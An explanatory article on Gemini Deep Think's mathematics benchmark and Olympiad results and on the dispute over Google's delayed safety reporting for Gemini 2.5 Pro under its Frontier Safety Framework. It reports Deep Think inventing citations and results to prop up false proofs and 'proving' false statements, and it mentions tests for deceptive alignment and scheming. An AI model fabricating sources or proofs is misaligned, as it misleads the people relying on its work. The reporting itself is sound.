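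FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model can succeed without a proof. Epoch AI gives an example based on a public sample problem that requires a formula from a specialized paper. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula. At other times it calculated the quantity for small cases, guessed the pattern and extended it. The benchmark's designers try to prevent such shortcuts but cannot rule them out.

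Epoch AI attributes Deep Think's progress mainly to better background knowledge and more accurate computation. Part of its evidence is that Deep Think did worse on problems that their writers rated as demanding more knowledge or precision, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.24, while the correlation with required creativity was only −0.09. This support is fairly weak because the correlations are small and show which problems Deep Think tended to fail, not what had improved since 2.5 Pro.

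Deep Think did worse on the proof tests. Epoch AI gave it two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it never solved either. Both problems are harder for people than any of the five that the IMO version solved in 2025.

In the first, a snail must cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it returns to the start but remembers the monster's position. The task is to find how many attempts guarantee a crossing.

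The answer is 3. On its first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. Every cell below that monster is safe, because no column contains more than one monster. If the monster is not at the edge of the board, the snail can reach those cells by going around it on either side. The one monster in the third row can block only one of these routes, so the second or third attempt succeeds. A monster at the edge requires a more elaborate path.

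Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten attempts at this problem, but its argument was invalid each time. In another four it answered 2,022. Grading only the final answers would have given it 40%, although a proof grader would have given the four correct answers no credit.

The second problem is about functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of rational numbers. Contestants must find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r), which is 2. Deep Think answered 1 in nine of its ten attempts. In the tenth, it found a function with two values but made up a result instead of proving that there can't be more. AlphaProof had solved this problem in 2024.

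Both problems were public before Deep Think's training data ended, so a correct solution could have come from memory, which makes the failures more informative. Ten failures don't rule out occasional success, though. A model that solved a problem a quarter of the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row.

Two professional mathematicians also tried the app version on their own work and considered it a useful assistant. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and in six of them it cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the results it claimed. Ivanisvili concluded that every reference needed checking, and found OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro considerably better in this respect. In Dan Romik's tests, the references appeared accurate. Deep Think also found a real logical error in a graduate textbook Romik had written, but it reported many other errors that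 weren't there.

Bad citations also appeared outside Ivanisvili's tests. Deep Think invented references to support false steps in the second Olympiad problem. Balunovic and colleagues had already seen ordinary 2.5 Pro cite nonexistent theorems when it couldn't find a proof, and Deep Think's extra thinking had not stopped this.

### What came next

Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, a gold-medal result, at the September 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. This showed that its abilities extended beyond mathematics but provided little evidence about its proofs.

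Gemini 3 Deep Think followed in December. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) gives a new result on the 2025 IMO problems, which Google computed itself by averaging four runs. The problems had been public for about seven months, so this was a different kind of evidence from the coordinators' grade. Luong and Mirrokni reported scores of up to 90% on the advanced IMO-ProofBench set for later versions of Deep Think, compared with 65.7% for the IMO version.

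Google's researchers also worked on problems without known answers. Feng and colleagues report that their agent Aletheia, which works much like Huang and Yang's loop, produced the mathematics of a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. They also report that it solved four open questions on its own in a survey of 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simpler agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, that earned full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad.

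By late 2026, Deep Think's 2025 scores were mainly of historical interest. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam. GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and 74% on questions drawn from recent research papers. Two AI systems then earned perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

Models improved less evenly at recognizing bad proofs. MathArena altered true results from new papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 16% because it usually produced a "proof" anyway. A variant of Huang and Yang's loop raised the Gemini model's score on one month's problems from 14% to 35%. In most of the remaining failures, the models kept trying to repair the proof instead of concluding that the statement was false.

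## The delayed model card and what the safety documents showed

A model that reasons better can help mathematicians, but it may also help someone plan a cyberattack or worse. Google had promised several governments that it would check its most capable models for such risks and report on them. It released 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025 without any safety results, and published a model card 22 days later, on April 16. Critics accused Google of breaking its promises, and Google denied it. The dispute is largely about what the promises required and whether they applied to an "experimental" release.

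### The promises

All the promises were voluntary. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, also quotes the definition of that scope: models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to include safety evaluations, with tests for dangerous capabilities as far as Google could responsibly disclose them.

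In October 2023, Google signed up to a G7 code of conduct that asks companies to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, add a third pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. (Some later press reports wrongly date this summit to February.)

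In the Seoul commitments, companies again promised public reporting. They also agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model", considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, quotes these two additional commitments in its briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

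2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope, since Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It is less clear whether the delay broke the promise. The Seoul wording requires companies to assess the risks before deployment, but none of the quoted clauses sets a deadline for publishing the results. Google could therefore argue that a late report still kept the promise. That defense is weak, because most people would expect the report to appear at about the time of the public release, when users and governments need it.

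### Three weeks without a card

Within days of the launch, Transformer called it one of the most irresponsible releases in recent memory. Its main complaint was that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had done any safety tests.

On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a report was on its way. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay. According to TIME, Doshi said that 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, meant to collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that Google would publish a model card when the model was ready for production. But Google had opened the model to all free users of Gemini a few days earlier.

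The card that appeared on April 16 was short. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and evidence of a "race to the bottom" on safety. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model's full release. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

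### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Critics most wanted the results from Google's procedure for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which was in force when 2.5 Pro came out, covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the acceleration of AI research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

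In each area, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels. These are abilities at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. One of the cyber levels, for example, is the ability to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Because it would be dangerous to discover such an ability late, Google also sets a lower alert threshold for each level:

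1. Google tests its most powerful models regularly, and also tests any model that may be an exceptional advance.
2. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests are unlikely to reach the critical level.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which may include more frequent tests or a pause in deployment.
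4. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google prepares a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards are adequate. A governance body must approve this before the model becomes generally available.

The second step works only if progress between tests is fairly gradual. The framework also contains no promises to the public. Google says only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards don't address. Any duty to publish test results therefore has to come from the voluntary pledges.

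### What each document contained

| Document | Date in 2025 | Results under the framework | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2.5 Pro card | April 16 | None | Not mentioned |
| Expanded 2.5 Pro card | April 28, revised May 9 | No critical level reached; cyber alert threshold reached | Mentioned but not named |
| Technical report | June | Same conclusions, with newer scores | Findings by subject, no names |
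| Deep Think card | August 1 | Two alert thresholds reached; one critical level undecided | Interim findings, no names |

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the first card did not mention the framework, citing experts including Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project. But a surviving copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, names the framework once, in a list of the kinds of evaluation Google used. The claim was therefore wrong, unless Google edited the card without changing its date.

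The experts' larger complaint was sound, because one line in a list does not show how close the model came to a critical level. Wildeford said Google had released too little information, too late, for anyone to verify its commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced in February of that year.

The safety figures in the April card cover more routine matters, such as how often the model broke Google's content rules compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May version of the card, published within weeks, gave different figures for the same model. The reported improvement in following instructions safely fell from 12.6% to 4.3%, while the reported reduction in rule-breaking text answers rose from 3.6% to 7.0%. Google said it had improved its tests, so the two sets of figures were not comparable.

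TIME dates the addition of the framework results to April 28, 34 days after the release. The 17-page May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains results for all four areas. The public could therefore learn that 2.5 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold before the technical report came out.

The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated only June 2025. It uses data from June 16 and covers versions of 2.5 Pro up to that of June 17, the day the model became generally available, so Google must have completed it around then or later. The report arrived about three months after the experimental release but no more than two weeks after the full one, although Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, writes that it seemed to arrive in late June, "months after the full version was released".

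### What the 2.5 Pro tests found

Google tested cyber skills with hacking challenges, the hardest of them at the level of an experienced professional. In the June report, the model had 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge, depending on the set, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is more lenient than best-of-32 scoring, but it suits a test of hacking ability because an attacker can keep trying and often see when an attack has worked.

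The March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, the set that Google considered most informative. The score in the June report was 6 of 12, which the Gemini Team called surprisingly high. The team still concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it struggled with many of the hard challenges. They did not say what score would reach that level, so readers cannot check the conclusion against a fixed standard.

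The tests of AI research skills raise a similar difficulty, because the June report does not give the threshold for an alert. Gemini's best runs on short engineering tasks scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, beating them on two tasks. This did not trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. Google argued, reasonably, that short, self-contained tasks are unusually easy for AI.

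The evidence on deceptive alignment was more reassuring. The model solved only 2 of 11 challenges that tested whether it could understand and exploit its own situation. An outside group found that it could scheme about as well as other models, but not well enough to cause catastrophic harm.

### Testing before and after the release

It is unclear whether Google ran the framework tests on 2.5 Pro before March 25. Its April 2 statement mentioned development and assurance evaluations, which are separate from the framework tests. The April card listed framework evaluations among those Google ran "prior to release", but the May version dropped that phrase. In the May version, Google added that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

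That reasoning follows the framework's second step and would have allowed Google to release 2.5 Pro before testing it fully. If Google did this, the public already had access to the model when Google learned that it had crossed the cyber alert threshold. Bankston's suspicion that the tests were unfinished is plausible, but it remains unproven because neither the cards nor the technical report gives the test dates.

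The timing of the UK government's testing is better established. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. In August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared 2.5 Pro with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said the institute had received the model only after the March 25 release, but did not give an exact date.

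Google could truthfully say that the institute was among its testers, but the institute's results cannot have informed the decision to release the model in March, though they could have informed the full release in June. The outside testing in the technical report also came too late for the March release, because it used a version from May 6, and it did not cover the final model.

PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly broke the promise to explain the role of outsiders. The second charge is better supported. The words "as appropriate" let companies decide which outside evaluations they need before deployment. But the promise to explain who took part required only a simple disclosure, and Google took more than four months to answer a direct question about it.

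### Does a public preview count as deployment?

On August 29, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, and the number of signatories has since grown to 63. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and makes three requests:

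- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outside testers involved and say when they did their testing.

The letter describes the first card but leaves out the results Google added on April 28 and in June, so it understates what the public knew by August. Its complaint about the missing names was still accurate. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

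Google's best argument for early release is that it helps the company find problems before a model becomes a finished product. Its framework similarly requires approval of a safety case before "general availability" but not before every kind of access. The argument would be persuasive for a small trial, such as the early testing of Deep Think.

This argument is much less persuasive for 2.5 Pro, which Google offered free to hundreds of millions of people. An "experimental" label does not prevent misuse. Nor does it affect the White House pledge, which covers "public releases" and does not use the word "deployment". The Seoul pledge does use that word, but a model offered to so many people has been deployed in any ordinary sense.

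Under Google's approach, a model could also remain experimental and never receive a card, as seems to have happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no card for it and notes that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

### The Deep Think card

By contrast, Google published Deep Think's model card on launch day, after extra safety evaluations. The findings were more serious than those for 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. The model also remained at the cyber alert threshold.

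The judgment about weapons rested mainly on expert opinion. Eight specialists from inside Google and seven from outside tested the model on scenarios and estimated how much it would help an attacker with few resources. They concluded that it gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages. However, in Google's broader tests, it did not consistently get users past every major obstacle. Outside testers also reported, in interim results, that it made mistakes only an expert would notice. Such estimates are uncertain, which helps explain why Google left the question open.

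As a precaution, Google blocked dangerous answers, monitored use with automated systems and human reviewers, and prepared to disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. Red teams tested these safeguards by trying to get around them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed an internal safety case before launch. The framework prescribes this process for a model that has reached a critical level, but Google had not determined whether this model had reached one.

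The precautions were less independent than they may seem, because Google wrote and reviewed the safety case itself and launched the model before outside testing was finished. Google also ran its evaluations on a preliminary implementation that differed slightly from the one subscribers received, although it did not think the differences mattered.

The card does not cover the stronger IMO version, and Google's index has no separate card for it. Few people use that version, which limits the risk of misuse, but the published safety results are not evidence about the most capable form of Deep Think.

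### Later models and the law

Google seems to have published cards more promptly since then. It released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, and the index gives the same dates for their cards. Other entries are harder to interpret because the index shows only when Google published or last updated a card. The date for 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, more than two months after the first card. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13, 2026, shows that a card exists but not that it came out with the model. Gemini 3 Deep Think has no entry of its own, possibly because Google treats it as part of Gemini 3 Pro.

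Legal requirements have also replaced some of the voluntary promises. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce severe risks. However, it does not generally require them to publish a full safety report at release. Under the code of practice that Google signed, companies send the detailed report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

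California's rule is closer to what Google's critics wanted. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim that exception for an experimental release, but the claim would be hard to defend if anyone could use the model for free.
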